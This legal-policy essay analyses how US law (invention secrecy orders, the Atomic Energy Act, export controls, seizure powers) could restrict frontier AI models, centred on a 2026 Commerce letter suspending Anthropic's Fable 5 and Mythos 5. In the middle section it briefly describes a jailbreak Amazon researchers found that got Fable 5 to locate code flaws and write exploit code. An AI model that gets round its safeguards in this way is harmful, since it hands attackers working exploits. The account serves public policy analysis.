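Examiners therefore screen new applications for security risks first. About 25 examiners do this work, spending about two minutes on each application, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The article covers a lawsuit in which the examiners' union had an interest in making security work sound minor. But the USPTO told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025 (USPTO, 2026), so most can hardly get more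 than a quick look.

The screeners work from a classified list of sensitive technologies. The most recent edition that the public can read in full dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents. The government also released a 2009 edition but blacked out almost everything below the main headings. An AI developer therefore cannot find out whether the current list includes training methods.

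The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the Commissioner of Patents to show an application to the defense agencies if publishing it "might" be detrimental to national security. If the head of any of those agencies concludes that publication "would be detrimental", the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The Federation of American Scientists notes that "detrimental" is a lower standard than the "damage" officials must expect before they classify a document. During a security review, the USPTO withholds publication for at least six months from filing or three months from referral, whichever is later, under a rule quoted in BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 120*.

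Some orders are much stricter than others. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) explains that the mildest lets an applicant use the technical data widely and seek patents in certain countries, but forbids disclosures that would break export law. If the application contains classified data, the applicant must treat the application like any other classified document. A general secrecy order covers the remaining cases.

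An order lasts one year, and the commissioner must renew it each time the agency says the national interest still requires secrecy. Congress set no limit on renewals. The Act also keeps an order in force throughout any national emergency declared by the president and for six months afterwards. The USPTO renews orders yearly even though at least one national emergency has been in force for decades, probably because presidents must name the emergency powers they are using.

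### Penalties and compensation

Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years. The Act sets a maximum fine of $10,000, which general sentencing law raises to $250,000 for an individual. The USPTO can also declare the application abandoned, and the inventor then loses the patent and any claim against the government. Inventors cannot avoid screening by filing abroad first, because a foreign filing for an invention made in the United States requires a license until six months after the American filing.

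While an order is in force, examiners with security clearances continue to assess the application in a secure location, but the USPTO will not grant the patent. The applicant can ask for permission to tell particular people, or petition to have the order lifted, for example by showing that someone has already published the invention. If the petition fails, the applicant has sixty days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Nestor thinks these challenges are unlikely to succeed because applicants may not know why an agency objected.

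An inventor can claim compensation for the harm a secrecy order causes and for any government use of the invention. Under the U.S. Code, this right begins when examiners say they would have allowed the patent if not for the order. The agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who never applied to the agency for compensation can sue after the patent issues.

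In 1958, the federal appeals court in New York held in *Halpern v. United States* that an inventor could sue for compensation while a secrecy order was still in force, in a closed courtroom if that would protect the secret. But a House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". Apart from any constitutional claim for a taken trade secret, an inventor has to prove what he would have earned from an invention he could not show to customers.

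### How often private inventors receive orders

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the USPTO's figures. The number of new orders had risen eightfold in four years.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders in effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
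| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

Private inventors, those working without government funding or contracts, received 76 of the 674 new orders over these five years, or about 11 percent. The share varies widely, and in fiscal 2018 it was about half (43 of 85 orders; Federation of American Scientists, 2018). The Navy requested nearly half of the 2024 orders, and the National Security Agency (NSA) requested only two. The increase therefore reflects more secrecy around research by the government and its contractors, and these figures show no sign of a campaign against private AI developers.

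### A cipher device and a voice scrambler

In April 1978, the government silenced private inventors with two secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for encrypting computer data. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and three partners had applied for one on the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, prompted both orders.

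Davida's university protested, and Nicolai took his story to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later attributed Davida's order to a bureaucratic error. Researchers elsewhere were already publishing strong ciphers. In August 1977, *Scientific American* had described one of them, the RSA system, which people still use to protect internet traffic.

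Nestor quotes the NSA director's 1979 admission that if the inventor had published in academic journals instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." An inventor could therefore avoid a secrecy order under the Act by publishing a cipher in a journal rather than describing it in a patent application.

### The constitutional objections

A secrecy order is a prior restraint, which means the government forbids speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court said that any prior restraint bears "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". The government lost that case even though the newspapers wanted to print classified government documents. Private inventors can argue that their position is stronger, because their information never belonged to the government.

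Inventors can also object that they do not get due process. An agency decides using criteria the inventor cannot read, and the administrative appeal goes to the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the USPTO.

The government has mostly kept judges from ruling on such objections. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no First Amendment challenge to a secrecy order on a private inventor. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic brought one in May 2014, when they sued the Air Force over a secrecy order on their 2007 patent application for a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sought compensation and asked the court to declare that the order violated their freedom of speech.

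The government had lifted the order by the time the judge ruled in September 2015. The Air Force argued that any restriction on the couple's speech was in the past, so they no longer had standing to ask for a declaration. The judge agreed and dismissed the speech claim. That December, the Air Force settled the case for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, more than eight years after the couple filed their application.

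An inventor who sues while a secrecy order is in force may face the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold sensitive evidence and sometimes end a case. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reported that the government used the privilege to defeat a suit over patented object-identification software, though that case may not have involved a secrecy order.

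If a court reached the constitutional question, the government would have a reasonable defense of the Act as a whole. The Supreme Court has long accepted that officials may stop people from publishing the sailing dates of troopships, and Nestor concedes that some inventions could be dangerous enough to justify an order. The government could also argue that nobody has to apply for a patent. That argument seems weaker when the inventor offers to give up the patent and publish, because withdrawing the application does not end the order. The best challenge would probably come from someone in Nicolai's position, with an active order on a product that competitors could already describe in print.

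### What an order would do to an AI developer

AI developers try to patent training methods. DeepMind, for example, applied to patent a way of teaching a model new tasks without it losing old skills, and in September 2025 a USPTO appeals panel overturned a finding that the method was only an abstract idea. Suppose the company in version A applied for a patent on a method that cut the cost of training by 90%. If a screener noticed the application and an agency objected, an order could stop the company from publishing the method, licensing it to another firm or explaining it at a conference. The company also couldn't share the method with researchers who lacked permission, who under some orders would include foreign colleagues in the same office.

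The company could still train models with the method, because the Act forbids disclosure rather than use. It could probably also sell access to those models, since customers would see the answers but not the training process. If examiners rejected the method as an abstract idea, the company could not claim compensation under the Act, because both routes to payment require an application that examiners would otherwise allow or a patent they have granted.

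A company that wanted to publish could avoid most of this by publishing before it applied for a patent. American law gives inventors a year to seek a patent after they disclose an invention, and since 2013 that grace period has covered more disclosures made abroad. A secrecy order on an already published method would achieve very little. The company would lose its patent rights in many other countries by publishing first, but some developers would accept that.

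A company hiding a model would not publish it or file a patent application. The Act does not require anyone to apply for a patent, report an invention or answer questions about one. Even if officials somehow issued a secrecy order on the hidden model in version A, it would only require the holders to keep the model secret, which they would already be doing.

The two engineers in version B are even less likely to file, since a patent application would give their employer a reason to ask who had invented what. The firm in version C might patent a drug that its model designed. The application would have to explain how to make and use the drug, but it could omit the model's capabilities. The risk of a secrecy order gives an insider who is still deciding whether to file one more reason to rely on trade secrecy.

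### The Atomic Energy Act and born-secret information

Congress wrote a much broader law for nuclear research. The Atomic Energy Act, which it passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, restricts "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) or the use of that material to produce energy. It exempts only data that the government has declassified. Lawyers call the restricted data "born secret" because the definition covers it from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out and no official has seen it.

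The government tested that rule in 1979 in *United States v. Progressive*, after *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He blocked publication in March, writing that a mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

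Six months later, another Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine published the article. The main judicial support for applying the born-secret rule to a private citizen's own work is therefore one trial judge's preliminary order.

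Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act addresses the problem that the Invention Secrecy Act leaves open. Anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must send the government a complete description within 180 days of discovering, or first having reason to believe, that it is useful for that purpose. The inventor can instead apply for a patent within that time, but the USPTO must then give the Energy Department access to the application. Anyone who willfully ignores this duty can be imprisoned for up to two years.

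That duty might already apply to some of a hidden model's work. If the model in version A devised a better way to enrich uranium, its researchers would be unwise to assume that the model, and not they, had "made" the discovery. They would have to report the enrichment method, and officials would then presumably ask how a software company had come up with it. A government lawyer might argue that the model itself was an invention useful in enriching uranium, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would also cover ordinary computers.

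### A born-secret rule for AI

The nuclear definition works as well as it does because it refers to particular materials and weapons. But a dangerous AI model and a translation program use largely the same mathematics. A law that made "all data" on training powerful models secret would cover university courses, published papers and free software, while one limited to dangerous discoveries would leave researchers unsure which results they could discuss. The United States also began with a near-monopoly on bomb design, which it does not have in AI.

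The NSA is now considering narrower restrictions, limited to AI code-breaking. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from December 2026, says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. The agency may also require security clearances for sensitive work in the field and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The Invention Secrecy Act would give the agency little help, because a company that finds a mathematical attack on a cipher does not need to patent it.

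*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies themselves had told the government about their unexpectedly fast progress, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. The arrangement therefore depended on disclosures that an insider determined to hide a model would not make.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that security experts doubt the clearance plan is feasible. The companies employ researchers from many countries, some of whom could lose access to work they wrote, and foreign competitors would continue their research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert.

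This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI research secret by law, but a much weaker one against making people report it to the government. Officials can benefit from an early warning even if a Chinese laboratory makes the same discovery a month later. A confidential reporting duty also avoids the main First Amendment problem with secrecy orders, because the company can still publish.

If Congress wanted to borrow from the Atomic Energy Act, section 151 would therefore be a better template than the born-secret rule. A similar law could require a report from anyone who has reason to believe that an AI model can do certain things, such as break into a defended network without human help. Like any rule based on abilities rather than computing power, it would give developers a reason not to test their models, but a company that used a model every day could hardly avoid learning what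 the model could do.

The 180-day deadline would have to be much shorter, because weights can be copied quickly. Congress should also keep section 151's rule that the duty to report falls on individuals. In version A, each researcher who knew what the model could do would then risk prosecution for staying silent, and the chief executive could keep the model secret only if all of them accepted that risk. The engineers in version B would probably ignore the law, since reporting the model would mean confessing that they stole it.

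## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Export-control law lets the government restrict a technology even if nobody has tried to patent it. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to require Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to show the government more of its future models before release.

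### A voluntary review that disclaimed licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to give officials an early look at such models with the developers' consent. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over worries about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

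In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told the NSA's director to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model still in development was covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

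Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This disclaimer limited only what officials could build under that section. A general clause at the end of the order preserved every power that agencies already had by law, including Commerce's export powers.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 came with safeguards that block most requests for help with hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend networks. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

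Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

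Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it knew of only one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company later tested weaker models, and several found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere.

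Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

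Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes him reserving the right to change that list "at any time". He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

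### How the letter worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and it can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a license for something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before imposing a broader public rule. Lutnick's letter instead covered nearly every foreigner.

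He relied on two provisions. Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), BIS can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), Commerce can impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

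The real risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence will use a model to attack American networks is the government's best reason for acting quickly, but it poorly justifies a ban that also covered Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto, so a control limited to Chinese customers would be easy to evade. That justifies wide limits on customers, whose identities are hard to check, but it is a much weaker reason to lock out Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company already knew.

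Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked eleven other questions, including whether rival models had the same abilities.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported him as saying that Commerce had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not need to. He explained that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. His answer describes how BIS ordinarily sends such letters, but it does not settle whether Commerce could treat Fable 5 as an emerging technology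 without first going through the process the House members had asked about.

### Whether a question to a model is an export

Even a flawless procedure would not have justified the order if Anthropic was not exporting anything. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers actual shipments or transmissions out of the United States, as well as releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. Letting a German engineer on a work visa study controlled chip designs in Texas therefore counts as an export to Germany. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

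Most of the dispute depends on what counts as a "release." BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines it as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreigner, or a spoken or written exchange of either. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, which stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release.

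In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Software companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes the opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has.

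The government's strongest reply is to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of a model's ability from its answers, a government lawyer could argue that selling answers transfers the technology piece by piece.

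Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet BIS excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the Review argues, a single answer from a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

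That comparison seems right for ordinary customers, who each learn almost nothing about how the model works. It is less convincing for an account that sends millions of carefully chosen questions. BIS could have tried to restrict that kind of bulk use, which would have been more modest than banning every foreign user.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another legal argument for the government. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some hacking tools. A model's answer that contains a working attack might therefore itself be controlled technology, and the customer clearly receives it. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without identifying any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help someone build. A narrower letter about such answers would have been easier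 to defend. The dispute would then have been about how well Anthropic's safeguards stopped them, and judges usually defer to officials on such technical questions.

Harvard Law Review also argues that Anthropic could have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument is hard to reconcile with the company's better one, since a model that has never left its servers has not been disseminated. The Review considers emergency economic powers an even weaker basis for the order.

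### The Legion lawsuit

The first court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sells litigation technology. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On June 23, it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the directive. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

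Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded every statute he could have relied on, and it invoked the major questions doctrine. Its focus on statutory limits makes sense because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. A company can still argue that an official had no power to act at all. The definition of "release" would have given Legion a good chance of winning that argument, at least for customers who only asked questions.

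Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. That left no directive for the judge to cancel, and no ruling on Legion's claims appears to have been published. Legion could have argued that the dispute was not over because Lutnick might send another letter, and he had reserved the right to adjust the license requirements in his June 26 letter. But a startup that has its model back has little reason to pay lawyers to make that argument. No court has therefore properly tested Commerce's reading of "release".

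### What Anthropic promised

In his letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, and to cooperate with the government on future work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. The company trained a new safety filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also promised to:

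- give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with other developers on a common voluntary standard.

Lutnick had used a power to restrict exports and obtained promises of disclosure. The provisions he cited do not require a developer to show officials a model it has not yet tried to export. Anthropic still had strong reasons to agree, because it was losing business every day and had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act had failed in February partly because he still had to issue an order and defend it. Lutnick issued his order first, so Anthropic would lose more business the longer it took to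 reach an agreement.

The letter probably gained him only earlier access, more staff time and a more formal arrangement with a company that was already cooperating. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and officials had already tested Fable 5. The company described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

### OpenAI's staged release

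The letter also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the arrangement as short-term. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

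The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the review is voluntary in name only. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay even without Anthropic's example, because it had been sharing models with federal testers for some time. But at the July hearing, Kessler came close to confirming the Center's point. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's order.

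This gives a president an easy way to get cooperation. He can leave the review voluntary, as he promised, while every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. The threat also depends less on the law than it seems to. Even if Legion was right about the word "release", a developer that fought the next letter would have to keep its model offline until a judge agreed, or risk up to twenty years in prison for its executives.

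### The framework nobody can read

On August 4, officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, compiled the main terms from reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but officials have not clearly defined those abilities or risks. When a model is nearly ready for launch, developers can submit it for up to 30 days. The framework appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including Chinese ones.

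During the review, the developer keeps the model in a secure environment with detailed access logs and limits its own employees' access. These restrictions are the only part of the process that affects a company's internal use of a model. They give developers a reason not to submit a model early, because a company whose engineers rely on a new model every day could lose a month of that work.

Classified tests are easy to justify, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, but secret rules about who must take the tests are harder to justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a simple threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public-records request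 for the framework in August, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished as of October 13.

Lutnick's letter had the same defect. The public learned of it because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies. A company with more to hide might have complied quietly, and its competitors would never have known that the government considered such models exportable technology. Even people who read the leaked text could not tell what Anthropic should have done differently or whether a rival's similar model would be treated the same way. Critics who suspected retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had no published standard to check the decision against.

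Officials could have published the legal basis for the order, the level of danger that justified it and the conditions for lifting it, while withholding the details of the working jailbreak to keep them from attackers. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

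### Models that only employees use

Amazon's researchers could find a jailbreak in Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. A developer that fears a letter like Lutnick's can avoid the risk by keeping its best model in-house for longer.

*Under the Radar*, an analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of any public model. Lutnick's letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some reports suggested that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June that faced no controls. A foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could in principle have worked on a better model. The review framework has a similar gap, because its 30-day review period comes before a planned release and never begins if a company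 plans no release.

The Institute would close the gap by having companies disclose any model that matches or beats their best model on the classified tests, whatever its stage of development. It suggests doing this through the voluntary framework, compulsory government access or regular reports, perhaps monthly. It does not say which statute would support the compulsory options. Reports would fit section 705 of the Defense Production Act reasonably well, while compulsory access would raise the unresolved arguments over Title I.

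In version A, where company leaders are hiding the model, officials could not name it in a letter because they do not know it exists. They could try describing it, for example as any unreleased model more capable than the ones on sale. If the letter were valid, its effect would depend on each employee's immigration status. Citizens and permanent residents could keep using the model, because sharing it among themselves inside the United States is not an export. The letter's reference to "in-country" transfers would not change that, since export rules use the term for transfers within a foreign country.

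Suppose ten of the forty people who know about the model are foreigners on work visas. Those who handle the weights or the training code would need a license, and the government would have a strong case for requiring one because these workers can inspect the technology itself. Those who only type questions into the model could make the same argument as Fable 5's customers. The company would probably lock out all ten anyway rather than risk prosecution.

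The other thirty could keep working. The company could apply for licenses for its foreign researchers, but then it would have to tell Commerce what the model was. It would probably move them to other projects and say nothing, since an is-informed letter does not require a reply. Lutnick could offer Anthropic relief in exchange for disclosure because Anthropic badly wanted its customers back. A hidden model has no customers, so its holder has much less to gain from a deal. The letter might still backfire on the chief executive by annoying ten people who know the secret.

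In version B, both engineers who took the model are American and their rented servers are in the United States, so their nightly trading involves no export. A letter to their employer would restrict a model that the company believes it deleted. Export law would matter only if the engineers moved the weights abroad or gave them to a foreign partner.

The letter would be most useful in version C. The firm's purchase of the weights was not an export, because a Delaware company counts as American even if a foreign government's fund owns shares in it. Sending the fund its copy would transmit the weights out of the country, so the firm could not rely on the argument about queries. Lutnick could require a license the same afternoon without declaring an emergency, and he would not face the exception for informational materials that complicates emergency economic powers. If the fund's country was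 not on the military-intelligence list, he might have to rely on the emerging-technology power, and the firm could challenge the missing interagency process.

The fund's director is harder to deal with. Letting him inspect the weights in the Texas data center would need a license. Telling him at a board meeting what the model can do probably would not, because a description of its abilities reveals nothing about how to build it, but he could still use that description to tell his government exactly what to ask for.

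## Taking possession of weights, computers or a company

An export license requirement can keep a model's weights in the country, but it leaves them with their owner. To take them, the government would have to seize the weights, the computers that run them or the whole company. No president has done this to an AI developer, but President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and government lawyers defending a seizure today would first have to address that decision.

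### The steel seizure

During the Korean War, after months of failed contract talks, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running. The order, which FindLaw reprints with the Supreme Court's opinion, left the managers in place, and Sawyer told the company presidents to run the mills for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

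Less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that no statute authorized the seizure. Two laws let a president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them. The government called the procedure in one of them, the DPA, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants to stop strikes. Black wrote that Truman's role as commander in chief did not justify the seizure either, because keeping labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

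The steel companies got their mills back intact, but a court could not so easily restore the secrecy of a developer's model weights. A trial judge ruled for the steel companies three weeks after the seizure, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. In three weeks, officials could copy the weights and start using them. A judge could later order them to delete every copy, but the developer would have no reliable way to check that they had.

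### Where an AI seizure would fall

Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had said about them.

A president's legal authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress passed a law letting the president take any model that could break into defended networks, or if the president met the conditions of an existing seizure law, judges would give him "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation". The developer could still demand payment but would probably not get the model back.

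If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. Government lawyers would argue that an AI seizure falls in this zone, since Congress has never decided whether a president may take model weights. Their argument would be strongest if the model were already attacking something, such as a hospital network, and officials took the servers for a few days to stop it.

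A president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he defies the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had already set procedures for taking over industrial property and Truman had ignored them. Most AI seizures would probably belong here too, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953, put conditions on the plant-seizure laws that remain, and limited confiscation under emergency economic powers to foreign owners during hostilities. The government could correctly reply that Congress wasn't thinking about computers in 1953, but Congress has had more than seventy years to restore the requisition power.

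### The lapsed power to requisition

The DPA's requisition title would have been the most useful of these laws. As first enacted, the *Defense Production Act of 1950* let the president take equipment, supplies, component parts, and the materials or facilities needed to make or operate them. He first had to determine that national defense needed the property, that the need was too urgent to allow delay or a search for another source, and that he had exhausted every other way of getting it on fair terms.

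AI chips are plainly equipment. Weights are harder to classify that way, though a lawyer could call them a component part of a working system. The president could also requisition only the "use" of property, which would suit a government that wanted to use a model for a month without owning it.

Congress could revive the title, but it would need to rewrite the provision on returning property. The 1950 text required the president, where feasible, to let former owners buy back their goods once the need had passed. A developer whose weights officials had copied would still have the weights. It would want the government to delete its copy, which the old law did not require.

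### Plants, mines and data centers

Two laws that let the president seize private facilities are still in force. The first, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, is part of the military draft law, the Military Selective Service Act, and can be used without a war or an emergency. It lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. If the company refuses the order or fails to fill it properly, he can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have an agency run it. An executive who willfully refuses to give the order the required priority, or to fill it on time, can go to prison for up to three years.

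For an order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of congressional session, during which either house may disapprove the order. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single house of Congress cannot veto executive action, so a disapproval might have no legal force. The president might still have to wait, however.

A data center is easily an "other facility", but it's doubtful that it produces "articles or materials", because a model's answers are more like a service. The history of the DPA supports that objection. Its allocation clause covered "materials and facilities" in 1950, and Congress later added "services", but Congress has amended the draft law's clause twice since 1970 without adding that word. The word "exclusively" also means that Congress would have to authorize buying the model for the military alone. A special military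 version might meet that requirement, but a general-purpose model that a company built for its own use probably wouldn't.

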